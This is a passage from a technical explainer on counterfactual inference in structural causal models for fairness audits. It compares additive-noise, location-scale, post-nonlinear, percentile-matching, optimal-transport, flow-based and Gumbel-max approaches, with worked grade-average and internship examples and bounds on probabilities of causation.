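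Wang and colleagues note that most, if not all, causal paths have unobserved intermediate steps, and suggest that additive models are perhaps best seen as approximations. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) shows that, under suitable conditions, one can remove variables from a structural causal model without changing the counterfactuals for those that remain. But the resulting model may no longer be additive, in which case recovering the noise by subtraction is not justified.

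### Wrong models that pass

A model whose residuals pass every test may still have an arrow backwards, as in the earlier regression of grades on A and the test score. If the noise terms are normal, the residuals from that regression are independent of both A and the test score, so no residual test can detect the mistake. Schultheiss and Bühlmann point out that jointly normal data pass these tests even if a hidden common cause has distorted the coefficients.

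Linear equations with normal noise are an exception, however. Wang and colleagues describe a 2008 result by Patrik Hoyer and co-authors, showing that data with an additive-noise model in one direction rarely have one in the other. If the noise is normal, only linear functions allow both directions. With a curved function, or a linear function and non-normal noise, the residuals are usually independent of the presumed cause only when the arrow points the right way.

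To choose between two causal directions, the analyst regresses each variable on the other, tests whether the residuals depend on the predictor, and prefers the direction with less evidence of dependence. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* proves that this procedure finds the right direction in large samples, provided the regression method is suitable and the data satisfy an additive-noise model in exactly one direction. A missing intermediate variable can break the second condition, because the residuals may then depend on the predictor even in the correct direction.

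In a fairness analysis, the method could help determine whether grades affect test scores or the reverse. It is less useful for arrows out of A because their direction is rarely in doubt. A test score cannot change an applicant's race, for example.

Hoyer's result is about which variable is the cause. Papers often describe it by calling additive-noise models "identifiable", which can be misleading because the result does not establish that the additive form is true. Even an analyst who knows every arrow in the causal graph may not know what would have happened to a particular person.

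### Two models with the same data

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) give a simple example in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*. T is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and U is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of T. Two models agree that Y = U when T = 1, but differ when T = 0:

- In the shift model, Y = U − 1.
- In the flip model, Y = −U.

Both models make Y uniform between −1 and 0 when T = 0, so they generate exactly the same data. Both also have the same arrow, from T to Y, and noise that is independent of T.

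For a person with T = 0 and Y = −0.2, the noise is 0.8 in the shift model, so Y would have been 0.8 if T had been 1. In the flip model, the noise is 0.2, so Y would have been 0.2.

The shift model is an additive-noise model, since Y = T − 1 + U. Fitting one would give group means of −0.5 and 0.5 and residuals with the same uniform distribution in both groups. The fitted model would pass every test, and subtraction would give 0.8 for this person even if the flip model were true.

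Neither more data nor a randomised experiment would distinguish the two models. Randomly assigning T would show how Y is distributed under each value of T, but both models already predict the same distributions. They differ in how they match people with T = 0 to people with T = 1, and nobody can observe the same person under both values.

Wang and colleagues show that a structural causal model can contain many assumptions of this kind. In a system with a binary covariate, treatment and outcome, requiring independent noise terms adds 104 constraints to the usual assumption that there are no unmeasured confounders. None of them is needed to estimate the average effect of the treatment. Most link outcomes under different hypothetical conditions, so even a randomised experiment cannot test them.

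Whether a flip is plausible depends on the feature. The abilities that raise one group's test scores are unlikely to lower another's. But if assertiveness raised men's performance ratings and lowered women's, part of the noise in those ratings would flip between men and women.

### When the data identify the counterfactual

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman also prove a positive result, which they credit to earlier work from 2020. Suppose the noise is a single number, independent of the causes, and Y either strictly rises with the noise for all values of the causes or strictly falls with it for all of them. Then, under mild smoothness conditions, the data identify every counterfactual value of Y.

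The reason is that people keep their rank. Since Y rises with the noise, the person at the 80th percentile of Y among those with T = 0 is also at the 80th percentile of the noise in that group. The noise is independent of T, so the same noise value is at the 80th percentile among those with T = 1, where it again produces the 80th percentile of Y. Writing F_t for the function that converts a value of Y into its percentile among people with T = t, the counterfactual is

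y' = F_t'⁻¹(F_t(y))

In the example, −0.2 is the 80th percentile of the values between −1 and 0. The 80th percentile of the values between 0 and 1 is 0.8, which is also the value the shift model gives. The theorem excludes the flip model because its Y rises with the noise when T = 1 and falls when T = 0.

An additive-noise model always satisfies the condition, because raising U by 1 raises f(T) + U by 1. The percentile formula then becomes y' = y + f(t') − f(t), which subtracts the old fitted value from y and adds the new one. In the unequal-spread example, the applicant keeps the same rank even though the noise is not additive. The 93rd percentile of grade averages is 3.1 when A = 1 and 3.8 when A = 0.

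The analyst does not have to recover the noise on its original scale, so percentiles would work as well as grade points. Relabelling the noise leaves the counterfactuals unchanged if the relabelling is one-to-one and the same for every value of the causes, because the prediction step reverses it.

*Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) states the result for a broader class of variables and includes models that allow unequal spread. It also gives a counterexample showing that independent noise is not sufficient without the condition that the outcome rises with the noise in every group or falls with it in every group. Residual tests can check independence but not this condition. Two models can always fit the same pair of group distributions, one preserving everyone's rank and the other reversing it, so only knowledge of the subject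 can justify preserving ranks.

### More than one noise term

The theorem also requires the noise to be a single number, although a noise term stands for many omitted causes. Treating these causes as one number does no harm when they always act through the same sum, but it causes problems if A changes their relative importance.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that observational data do not in general identify counterfactuals when the noise has two or more dimensions. Their proof uses the fact that two independent standard normal variables have the same joint distribution after any rotation. If a model rotates the noise for some values of the causes and not for others, it fits the data exactly as well as before but usually gives different counterfactuals.

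Applied to the grade example, with a spread of 0.4 in both groups, the noise could be

0.4U₁ when A = 1

0.4(U₁ cos θ + U₂ sin θ) when A = 0

for any angle θ. The data are the same for every angle. The applicant with a residual of 0.3 has U₁ = 0.75 and a counterfactual grade average with mean 3.2 + 0.3 cos θ and standard deviation 0.4 |sin θ|. If θ is 0, the answer is 3.5, as in the additive model. At 90 degrees the applicant's actual grades carry no information about the counterfactual, which averages 3.2. At 180 degrees the answer is 2.9. An analyst who reports 3.5 has therefore assumed an angle of 0.

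Missing intermediate variables are one source of extra noise terms. In the chain that Cai and colleagues describe, leaving out X₂ gives X₃ two noise terms, N₂ and N₃. Suppose X₁ = 0 and X₃ = 0.3. N₃ must then be close to 0.3, but N₂ could be almost anything, because it hardly affects X₃ when X₁ = 0. If X₁ had been 0.5, N₂ would have had a large effect on X₃, which could have been anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2, and even someone who knew the true equations could not narrow this to one value.

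### Searching for a rival model

Proofs are available only for certain classes of model, so Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose a computational check. The analyst fits one model in the usual way, then trains a second to fit the data equally well while producing counterfactuals as different as possible from the first model's. The largest difference found estimates how wrong the first model could be.

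They tried this on two simulated systems. In the first, a single noise term affected the brightness of an image, and the theorem applied. The second model's fit worsened as soon as training pushed it to disagree, as expected if the data identify the counterfactuals. In the other system, the noise was two-dimensional, and the second model kept a good fit until its disagreement reached about 1. On the scale used, that is as large as the typical squared change produced by the intervention.

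A search restricted to additive-noise models will find almost no disagreement about the counterfactuals, because any two such models that fit the data agree on them. To learn anything about the additive assumption, the analyst has to allow a rival model that violates it, and then judge whether that model is believable.

### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers widen the class of models whose counterfactuals can be identified from data. In *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, Chen and Du (2025) allow a variable and its noise to have several components. For example, a test might have a verbal and a maths score. The verbal score must rise with the first noise component, while the maths score may depend on both components but must rise with the second. If the noise is also independent across variables and the causal order is known, the data identify the answer to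 every counterfactual question about the system. The order of the components is a further assumption, since putting maths first can give different answers. The result does not make counterfactuals identifiable for a single score with two noise terms.

In *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, Tan, Chen and Du (2026) allow the noise to raise a variable in some contexts and lower it in others. Their motivating case is physical contact, where the same small disturbance can move an object in opposite directions depending on how a robot touches it. In simulations with abrupt reversals of this kind, their method had a mean squared counterfactual error of 0.16, compared with 0.73 for an additive-noise model.

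They still need to replace the assumption they drop with another, that the noise in any two models that fit the data corresponds in the same way in every context. They show why with a counterexample in which the noise is normal. The models Y = U and Y = sgn(X)U, where sgn(X) is 1 or −1 according to the sign of X, generate the same data, but for someone with X = 1 and Y = y, changing X to −1 gives y in the first model and −y in the second.

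Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, restrict the equations less tightly and instead use data from several environments, such as regions or years. They assume that the equations are the same in every environment while the noise distributions differ. Under their conditions, data from a base environment and two others identify the causal directions, the equations up to a relabelling of the noise, and the counterfactuals.

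Data from a second environment can help distinguish between models such as the shift and flip models. Suppose that in another region the mean of U is 0.6 instead of 0.5. The mean of Y when T = 1 rises to 0.6 in both models. When T = 0, it rises from −0.5 to −0.4 in the shift model but falls to −0.6 in the flip model, so data from the second region would show which model is wrong.

The conditions are hard to meet in a fairness analysis. Race would have to affect grades in the same way in every region or year, while the distribution of every noise term would have to change between them. The theory also assumes smooth, continuous variables, which excludes a binary A. It assumes no selection, but the law school data cover only students whom schools had already admitted. Montagna and Locatello tested their method only on simulated data, and only for how well it recovered the causal order. They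 present it mainly as a check on the theory.

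## Replacing the additive form when the noise differs between groups

When the residuals are distributed differently across groups, the analyst can still fit the model, recover the noise, change A and recompute, but with a different form of equation. The alternatives differ mainly in how they recover the noise and how much data they need.

### Location-scale models

A location-scale model lets a feature's causes affect its spread as well as its mean. Writing C for the feature's direct causes, including A, the equation is

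X = f(C) + g(C)U

where g is always positive. To recover the noise, the analyst divides the residual by the fitted spread:

Û = (x − f̂(C)) / ĝ(C)

The counterfactual feature is f̂(C') + ĝ(C')Û, where C' is the set of causes after the change. If g is constant, this is the additive model. The extra assumption is that only the mean and spread of the feature's distribution depend on its causes.

In the unequal-spread example, this model gives the applicant the correct counterfactual grade average of 3.8, whereas subtraction gave 3.5. The difference also affects later features. In the earlier test score equation, each grade point adds 8 test points, so the applicant's counterfactual test score is 10 + 8 × 3.8 + 1.2 = 41.6 instead of 39.2.

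If A is the only cause, the fitted spread is each group's standard deviation. With continuous causes, a simple method is to fit f first and then regress the absolute residuals on the same causes. Strobl and Lasko (2022) measure spread this way, as the average distance from the mean, in *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes with the Heteroscedastic Noise Model*. Using the standard deviation instead would multiply everyone's recovered noise by the same factor and leave the counterfactuals unchanged.

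Another method fits both functions at once by maximum likelihood, assuming normal noise. If the analyst models the mean μ and variance σ² directly, the likelihood may have several peaks, and the software can stop at the wrong one. *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* avoids this by modelling μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²) instead, which makes the log-likelihood concave, so any peak the software finds is the highest. The log-likelihood is concave when the analyst chooses a fixed set of curves as inputs, but not when a neural network learns them. In the paper's experiments, the method overfitted much less on small datasets than the usual approach of estimating the mean and spread in turn.

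Dividing by an estimated spread creates a new risk, because an estimate that is too small inflates the recovered noise. If the fitted spread for this applicant were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the recovered noise would be 6 instead of 1.5, and the counterfactual grade average would be 5.6 on a scale that stops at 4.0. The smallest fitted spreads are worth checking before using any counterfactuals.

### Post-nonlinear models

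Sometimes the noise is additive on a different scale from the one in the data. Incomes, for example, often differ between groups by a ratio, which becomes a constant difference after taking logarithms. A post-nonlinear model has the form

X = h(f(C) + U)

where h is a one-to-one function that is the same for everyone. The analyst undoes h and then subtracts:

Û = h⁻¹(x) − f̂(C)

The counterfactual is h(f̂(C') + Û).

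This can solve the earlier problem of counterfactual grades above the maximum. Suppose grade averages run from 1.5 to 4.0, and let

h⁻¹(x) = log((x − 1.5)/(4.0 − x))

which stretches the scale near both ends. If typical grade averages are 2.8 when A = 1 and 3.2 when A = 0, the gap on the new scale is about 0.67. An applicant with A = 1 and a grade average of 3.9 then has a counterfactual average of 3.95, where subtraction gave 4.3. For an applicant with 3.1, nearer the middle of the scale, the result is 3.44, close to the 3.5 from subtraction. (A grade average of exactly 4.0 has no finite value on the new scale.)

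If the analyst chooses h in advance, the model needs no more data than an additive one. Estimating h from the data is harder, especially near the ends of the scale, where there are few people.

A post-nonlinear model cannot account for every difference in spread. If A is the only cause, changing it shifts everyone by the same amount on the transformed scale, so every feature value moves in the same direction. In the unequal-spread example, applicants with A = 1 and grade averages above 2.4 would have had higher grades if A were 0, but those below 2.4 would have had lower ones. No choice of h can reproduce this, although a location-scale model can.

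Fairness researchers know of both models but do not always use them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) lists them as alternatives that also make counterfactuals identifiable, but keeps additive noise "for the sake of simplicity".

### Keeping each person's percentile

The most general of these methods for a single feature assumes no particular equation. It uses the percentile formula from the identification theorem, taking the recovered noise to be a person's percentile on the feature among people with the same values for all its causes.

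The assumption, often called rank preservation, is that if two applicants have the same value of A and the same other causes, the one with higher grades would still have higher grades if both had the other value of A. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* that this is slightly weaker than requiring each person's noise to stay the same when A changes and the feature to increase with the noise. In their example, a person's noise is U₀ under one condition and U₀³ under the other. Someone whose noise is 2 under the first has noise of 8 under the second, but cubing keeps everyone in the same order, so matching percentiles still gives the right answer.

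Quantile regression can estimate the percentiles. To fit the 90th percentile, the analyst penalises predictions that are too low nine times as heavily as those that are too high, which pushes the fitted curve up until about 90% of people lie below it. Wu and colleagues criticise an earlier method that fits a single quantile model to both groups, because the relationship between the causes and the outcome may differ between the groups. That method also has to find a separate percentile for each person before calculating the counterfactual. They instead propose estimating the counterfactual directly by minimising a loss function that has a single best solution.

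### When the methods agree

If both groups' noise is normal, the percentile formula simplifies to

x' = μ_a' + (σ_a'/σ_a)(x − μ_a)

where μ and σ are each group's mean and standard deviation. This is also the location-scale counterfactual. If the standard deviations are equal, the ratio is 1 and the formula is subtraction. More generally, percentile matching agrees with subtraction whenever the noise has the same distribution in both groups, and with a location-scale model whenever the distributions differ only in mean and spread.

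The methods disagree when the noise distributions have different shapes. Suppose the mean grade averages are still 2.8 for A = 1 and 3.2 for A = 0, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.4. The noise is normal when A = 1. When A = 0, it is 0.4(1 − E), where E has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so grades bunch near the top and have a long lower tail. An applicant with A = 1 and a grade average of 3.4 is at the 93rd percentile. Subtraction and the location-scale model both give a counterfactual average of 3.8, which is above the A = 0 group's maximum of 3.6. Percentile matching gives 3.57.

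Plotting one group's percentiles against the other's would reveal this difference in shape, which comparing only means and standard deviations would miss. The points lie on a straight line only if the two distributions have the same shape. If the line has a slope of 1, subtraction is enough.

### Fair data adaptation

*Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) applies percentile matching to a whole causal graph. The accompanying R package, fairadapt, changes everyone's features to the values they would have had in a chosen baseline group.

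In one example, sex affects education, and both affect salary. If a woman is more educated than 60% of women, the software changes her education to the level of a man who is more educated than 60% of men. It then finds the percentile of her salary among women with her actual education, and sets her adapted salary to the value at that percentile among men with her adapted education.

Plečko and Meinshausen estimate these percentiles with quantile regression forests. An ordinary random forest predicts an average over similar people, but a quantile regression forest keeps all of those people's values, so it can also estimate the share that fall below a given value. Plečko and Meinshausen chose the method for its speed, and acknowledge that forests may work less well when the spread of the noise varies. An analyst who adopts percentiles because of unequal spread should therefore check that the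 forest reproduces each group's spread.

The analyst can exempt features from adaptation by declaring them "resolving", meaning that the effect of A on them is not discriminatory. Plečko and Meinshausen give the example of university departments. In a well-known admissions dataset, women applied more often to departments with low admission rates, and an analyst might regard that as a free choice that the adaptation should preserve.

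If no features are resolving, the adapted features have the same distribution in both groups, so any predictor that uses only them satisfies demographic parity. This guarantee requires the right causal graph and accurate estimates of the percentiles. It doesn't require rank preservation, the assumption that people would have kept their percentiles, because demographic parity depends only on the group distributions. Counterfactual fairness does require rank preservation, which Plečko and Meinshausen say nobody can test, even in principle.

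They offer several arguments for matching percentiles anyway. It changes people's features as little as possible overall while making the distributions equal. It also keeps people in order, and they argue that a counterfactual in which very successful people lost their high rank would be hard to defend as fair. These are reasons to want a fairness method to preserve ranks, but they are not evidence about what would have happened to anyone.

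Plečko and Meinshausen tested the method on two datasets. The Adult data contain census records of 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In the usual causal graph for these data, sex is independent of age and race, but in the sample women were more likely than men to be in their early twenties and to be Black. Plečko and Meinshausen therefore kept only the records of white people and matched the ages of men and women, leaving 26,052 records. The COMPAS data contain US criminal records, and the task is to predict reoffending within two years.

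They compared their method with four others over 20 random splits of each dataset, measuring accuracy and the gap in positive predictions between groups. On the Adult dataset, no other method did better on both measures. On COMPAS, only a method that reweights the training data did better on both, and only slightly.

They also list adapted offence counts for five non-white men aged 30, with white people as the baseline:

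| Juvenile felonies | Adapted | Prior offences | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 11 |
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 9 |

An additive model in which race alone affected prior offences would have subtracted the same number from each man. Here the reductions range from 1 to 9. The man with 20 prior offences ends up with fewer than the man with 17, probably because the adaptation removed his two juvenile felonies before it calculated his prior offences. The method keeps a person's rank only among people with the same causes, so two people with different histories can change order.

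### Sequential transport

Optimal transport is a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another while minimizing a total penalty that grows with how far each value moves. For a single feature, matching percentiles minimizes this penalty. For several features at once, the best mapping does not depend on which features cause which.

Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025), in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, combine transport with a causal graph. They go through the features in causal order and match percentiles for one feature at a time, given the values of its causes. The approach has much the same logic as fair data adaptation, but uses weighted averages over similar people instead of forests. (*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* also uses transport, but its counterfactuals draw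 new noise instead of reusing the person's own.)

The causal order can affect the result. In a simulation with two features, one person's predicted score was 18.2%. Their counterfactual score was 61.4% if the first feature caused the second and 56.3% if the second caused the first. Ordinary transport, which uses no causal graph, gave 56.5%.

In another simulation, where the two features were independent within each group, adding an unnecessary arrow between them in either direction barely changed the counterfactuals. This supports the cautious default of including an arrow when in doubt, but extra causes make conditional percentiles harder to estimate. One version of the method stores percentiles on a grid with 15 points per variable, so a feature with one cause besides A needs 225 values per group, and a feature with three needs more than 50,000.

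Fernandes Machado and colleagues also compared three methods on real data. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression without the protected attribute. They then replaced the features of everyone in the disadvantaged group with counterfactual ones and measured the average change in the predicted probability:

| Data and predicted outcome | Ordinary transport | Fair data adaptation | Sequential transport |
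|---|---|---|---|
| Law school: above-median first-year grades | +0.18 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Adult: income above $50,000 | +0.12 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| COMPAS: reoffending | −0.09 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

On the law school data, the three methods give nearly the same estimate. On the Adult data, the largest estimate is twice the smallest. On COMPAS, ordinary transport implies that non-white defendants' average predicted risk would be 9 percentage points lower if they were white, while sequential transport implies no change, so an auditor could reach opposite conclusions depending on the method.

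The features probably explain much of this. The law school model uses only grades and test scores, which are nearly continuous. The other datasets include categories such as occupation and marital status, which have no percentiles to match. For these, Fernandes Machado and colleagues draw a category at random from the other group's probabilities, without using the person's original category. Fair data adaptation instead changes categories as little as possible.

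### Flows and image models

Neural networks can also represent an invertible equation. A normalizing flow turns noise with a known distribution into a feature through a series of invertible steps, which depend on the feature's causes. Training adjusts the steps to make the observed data as probable as possible. Running the steps backwards on a person's features recovers the noise.

For one feature with one noise term, any increasing flow that fits the data perfectly gives the same counterfactuals as percentile matching, because only one increasing function turns a given noise distribution into a given group's distribution. In practice, a flow helps because it can estimate smooth percentiles when a feature has many causes.

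Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues note that additive, location-scale and post-nonlinear models can all be inverted in this way. But the rotation example showed that invertible models with several noise terms can still give different counterfactuals, so a network can be invertible without recovering the right noise.

The problem is most serious for images, which an auditor might need for a predictor that reads photographs or medical scans. An image's noise has to represent everything the causal model does not name, such as the background of a photograph or the settings of a scanner. Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, compare how existing methods recover it:

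- A variational autoencoder uses one network to compress the image into a short code and another to reconstruct it. The recovered noise is the code plus whatever the reconstruction misses.
- A diffusion model generates images by gradually removing random noise. Running the process backwards turns an existing image into a grid of noise.
- One recent method recovers three things from the same image: a grid of noise, a code for the content and a set of guidance signals.

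The recovered noise therefore depends on the design of the model as well as on the image. Vishnubhatla and colleagues use this dependence to distinguish abduction from inversion, which researchers often treat as the same. Abduction recovers the noise terms of a stated structural causal model. Inversion starts from an image generator and finds an input from which the generator approximately reproduces the image. This is a numerical procedure and by itself guarantees nothing about counterfactuals.

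The two are the same when the generator is the causal model's own equation for the image, trained as part of that model. Even then, the counterfactuals are only as trustworthy as the model's assumptions. Vishnubhatla and colleagues cite one method that identifies image counterfactuals by requiring the generator to learn a particular kind of optimal transport. This requirement must apply during training, so an analyst cannot add it later to a generator trained for another purpose.

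They tested how much inversion contributes by comparing it with a method that edits the image directly and never recovers any noise. In one test, both methods used the same generator to enlarge the fluid-filled ventricles in 273 brain scans from 91 people:

| Measure | Inversion | Direct editing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the requested change achieved | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| Distance from the original after changing the scan and changing it back | 0.43 | 0.05 |
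| Unstable results | 15 | 0 |

The distance estimates how different two images look to people, with 0 meaning identical. Inversion made more of the requested change but preserved less of the original scan. Changing the attribute back should return the original scan exactly, as it always does with subtraction, but the scans inversion returned were far from identical to the originals.

In another experiment, which used photographs of celebrities, a generator trained from scratch often produced similar faces regardless of the original photograph. Neither of the study's two main measures detected this, because the faces had the requested attribute and were about as far from the originals as a genuine counterfactual would be. This would be a serious failure in an audit, because the counterfactual would no longer depict the same person. A simple check is to compare different people's counterfactual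 images with one another.

### Choosing a method

A more flexible model always fits the training data at least as well as a simpler one that it contains. *On the pitfalls of Gaussian likelihood scoring for causal discovery* (2022) points out that letting the spread of the noise vary can never lower the fitting score. The analyst should therefore compare the models on held-out data and check whether the more flexible one makes the recovered noise independent of A.

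Flexibility also has a cost in precision. Suppose an applicant with A = 1 is 1.5 standard deviations above the group's mean. That group is very large, but the other has only 50 people, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the noise is normal in both groups, the typical error in the applicant's counterfactual grade average is:

| Standard deviation when A = 1 | Subtraction | Location-scale | Percentiles |
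|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Subtraction requires estimating only the small group's mean. The location-scale model also requires the group's standard deviation, and percentile matching requires its 93rd percentile, above which there are only three or four people. Subtraction is best when the spreads are equal and still better than percentile matching when they differ slightly, but it is by far the worst when they differ a lot.

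It is reasonable to start with subtraction and add complexity only where the checks show a need for it. If the residuals differ mainly in spread, a location-scale model should be enough. A feature that has a natural limit or varies multiplicatively may need a transformation. Percentile matching is most useful when the residual distributions differ in shape and both groups are large. Flows are worth considering when a feature has many causes, and image generators only when the predictor takes images.

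None of this helps if people would not have kept their ranks. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes*, study the case in which ranks reverse, as in the flip model. The percentile formula becomes

x' = F_a'⁻¹(1 − F_a(x))

where F_a(x) is the share of people with attribute value a whose feature value is at most x. In the unequal-spread example, the applicant at the 93rd percentile moves to the 7th, so the counterfactual grade average is 2.6 instead of 3.8.

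Kawakami and Tian consider it plausible that people keep their ranks when both outcomes depend on a shared trait, or when the two conditions differ only in intensity. They suggest that ranks might reverse when an intervention mainly helps people who would otherwise do badly, as remedial teaching can. But to reverse the order completely, remedial teaching would have to lift the weakest students above the strongest, not just narrow the gap between them.

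An analyst who accepts neither assumption can still calculate bounds on the average squared change across individuals. Kawakami and Tian show that this average is smallest when everyone keeps their rank and largest when ranks reverse. In the unequal-spread example, it lies between 0.20 and 0.52, or a typical change of 0.45 to 0.72 grade points. Subtraction implies that everyone's grade average changes by exactly 0.4, which is below this range. The bounds therefore rule out the additive model in this case without any assumption about ranks, but they apply only to the population and do not determine an individual applicant's counterfactual.

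## Features whose noise has no single recoverable value

The methods described so far infer one noise value from each feature value. That is impossible for a yes-or-no feature, because people with different noise values can have the same feature value. The same is true of categories, counts and unobserved causes such as a student's knowledge. In these cases the analyst can recover only a distribution over noise values, and the counterfactual depends much more on assumptions that the data cannot test.

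### Subtraction with a yes-or-no feature

Suppose X = 1 if an applicant has done an internship, and that 30% of applicants with A = 1 have done one, compared with 60% of those with A = 0. A regression of X on A returns these two shares as its fitted values, so there are four possible residuals:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| A = 0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

The residuals average zero in each group, so they are uncorrelated with A. But all four values are different, so each residual identifies the applicant's group, and a flexible predictor that takes the residuals as inputs can in effect use A.

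Subtraction also gives counterfactual features that are not possible values of X. For an applicant with A = 1 and no internship, it gives 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. These results can't be interpreted as probabilities either, because the same calculation gives 1.3 for an applicant with A = 1 who did an internship.

### Three answers for one applicant

It is better to ask for the probability that the applicant with A = 1 and X = 0 would have done an internship if A had been 0, which depends on how the noise works.

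Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe an equation with a threshold. U is uniform between 0 and 1, and X = 1 if U is at most the group's share, which is 0.3 for this applicant's group and 0.6 for A = 0. This applicant has no internship, so U lies between 0.3 and 1, a range of length 0.7. If A had been 0, the applicant would have had an internship if U was between 0.3 and 0.6, which has probability 0.3/0.7 = 0.429.

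Alternatively, each value of A could have its own independent noise term. The applicant's record then contains no information about the noise that would have applied if A had been 0, so the probability is the share in the A = 0 group, 0.6.

To see what is possible without either assumption, divide applicants into four types according to what they would do under each value of A. The table gives the number of each type per 100 applicants in three models that all fit the data:

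| Would do an internship | One threshold | Independent worlds | Opposite extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under both values of A | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| Only if A = 0 | 30 | 42 | 60 |
| Only if A = 1 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Under neither | 40 | 28 | 10 |

To match the data, the first two rows must add up to 60, and the first and third must add up to 30. If q is the number in the second row, the first row is 60 − q and the third is q − 30. Neither can be negative, so q lies between 30 and 60. Applicants with A = 1 and no internship belong to the second or fourth type, which together always number 70. The probability therefore lies between 30/70 (0.429) and 60/70 (0.857).

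Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the general formula and prove that these bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions. The formula assumes that A and X have no hidden common cause.

The threshold model gives the lower bound because it assumes that no applicant is of the third type. This assumption, called monotonicity, is the version of rank preservation for yes-or-no features. It would fail if some applicants with A = 1 got their internships through a scheme reserved for their group. Under the threshold model, an applicant with A = 1 who did an internship would certainly have done one if A had been 0. Without monotonicity, the bounds on that probability are 0 and 1.

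The choice between the first two models also helps explain why the COMPAS results in the previous section conflict. Sequential transport treats categories as the independent-worlds model does, while fair data adaptation is closer to the threshold model.

### Narrowing the range

Other features can narrow the bounds. Suppose half of each group comes from cities and half from rural areas, and that A does not affect where applicants come from. Among city applicants, 50% of those with A = 1 and 90% of those with A = 0 have done an internship. Among rural applicants, the shares are 10% and 30%. The overall shares are still 30% and 60%, but for an applicant with A = 1 and no internship, the bounds are 0.8 to 1 if the applicant is from a city and 0.22 to 0.33 if the applicant is rural. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens bounds of this type for analysts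 who know only part of the causal graph.

Another approach is to choose a range of plausible correlations between a person's factual and counterfactual outcomes and report how the results vary, as Bodik (2026) proposes in *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome*. For a numerical feature with equal spread in both groups, a correlation of 1 gives the same answer as subtraction, and a correlation of 0 gives the other group's average.

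Bodik proves that the data cannot determine the correlation between the two outcomes, but argues that it is usually positive because the same unobserved causes affect both. Bodik also reports positive correlations in more than 30 real datasets, typically above 0.5. In the internship example, the threshold model has a correlation of 0.53, the highest possible with shares of 30% and 60%. Assuming only that the correlation is not negative narrows the range from 0.429–0.857 to 0.429–0.6.

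### Using a distribution as the recovered noise

In the threshold model, the recovered noise for each applicant is a range. Replacing that range with its midpoint would reveal the applicant's group, as the residuals do, because the midpoints are 0.15 and 0.65 when A = 1 and 0.3 and 0.8 when A = 0.

A single random draw from each applicant's range has the same distribution for both values of A. When A = 1, 30% of the draws are spread evenly between 0 and 0.3 and the other 70% between 0.3 and 1, so together they are uniform between 0 and 1, as they are when A = 0. The disadvantage is that two applicants with identical records can receive different noise values.

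Kusner and colleagues point out that when A and X do not determine the noise, its distribution after abduction usually depends on A. A predictor that averages over this distribution may then violate demographic parity, whereas one that uses only the noise recovered from a correct additive-noise model satisfies it.

### Several categories

A feature with several categories, such as occupation, needs a more elaborate equation. One option is to lay the categories end to end between 0 and 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and pick the one where a uniform U falls. But the order of the categories can change the counterfactual.

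Oberst and Sontag give an example with four categories, whose probabilities change from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Someone observed in the second category has U between 0.25 and 0.5. With the categories in numerical order, this person moves to the third, which is odd because the third category has become less likely while the second is as likely as before. Swapping the last two categories in the order moves the same person to the fourth instead, and no data can show which order is right.

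Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability to exclude results like the first. Under this condition, a person observed in one category can move to another only if the ratio of the second category's probability to the first's has increased.

Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. Writing p_j(A) for the probability of category j in a group, the equation is

X = the category j with the largest value of log p_j(A) + G_j

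Each category has its own independent noise term G_j, drawn from the right-skewed standard Gumbel distribution. A computer can generate one as −log(−log V), with V uniform between 0 and 1. With this noise, the model selects each category with probability p_j(A). Changing A changes the probabilities but not the noise terms, so another category can replace the observed one only if its log probability rises by more than the observed category's. With two categories, the model gives the same answer as the threshold model, which is 0.429 in the internship example.

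Abduction has to find noise values for which the observed category has the largest total of log probability and noise. The simplest method is to draw many sets of noise terms and discard those in which another category has the largest total. A faster method uses the fact that the largest total has a standard Gumbel distribution whichever category it belongs to. The analyst draws that total first, draws the other totals from Gumbel distributions cut off at its value, and subtracts log p_j(A) from each to recover the noise. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* uses the same property for categorical features. Once the noise is drawn, the analyst adds it to the new log probabilities and records the category with the largest total. Repeating the whole process builds up a distribution.

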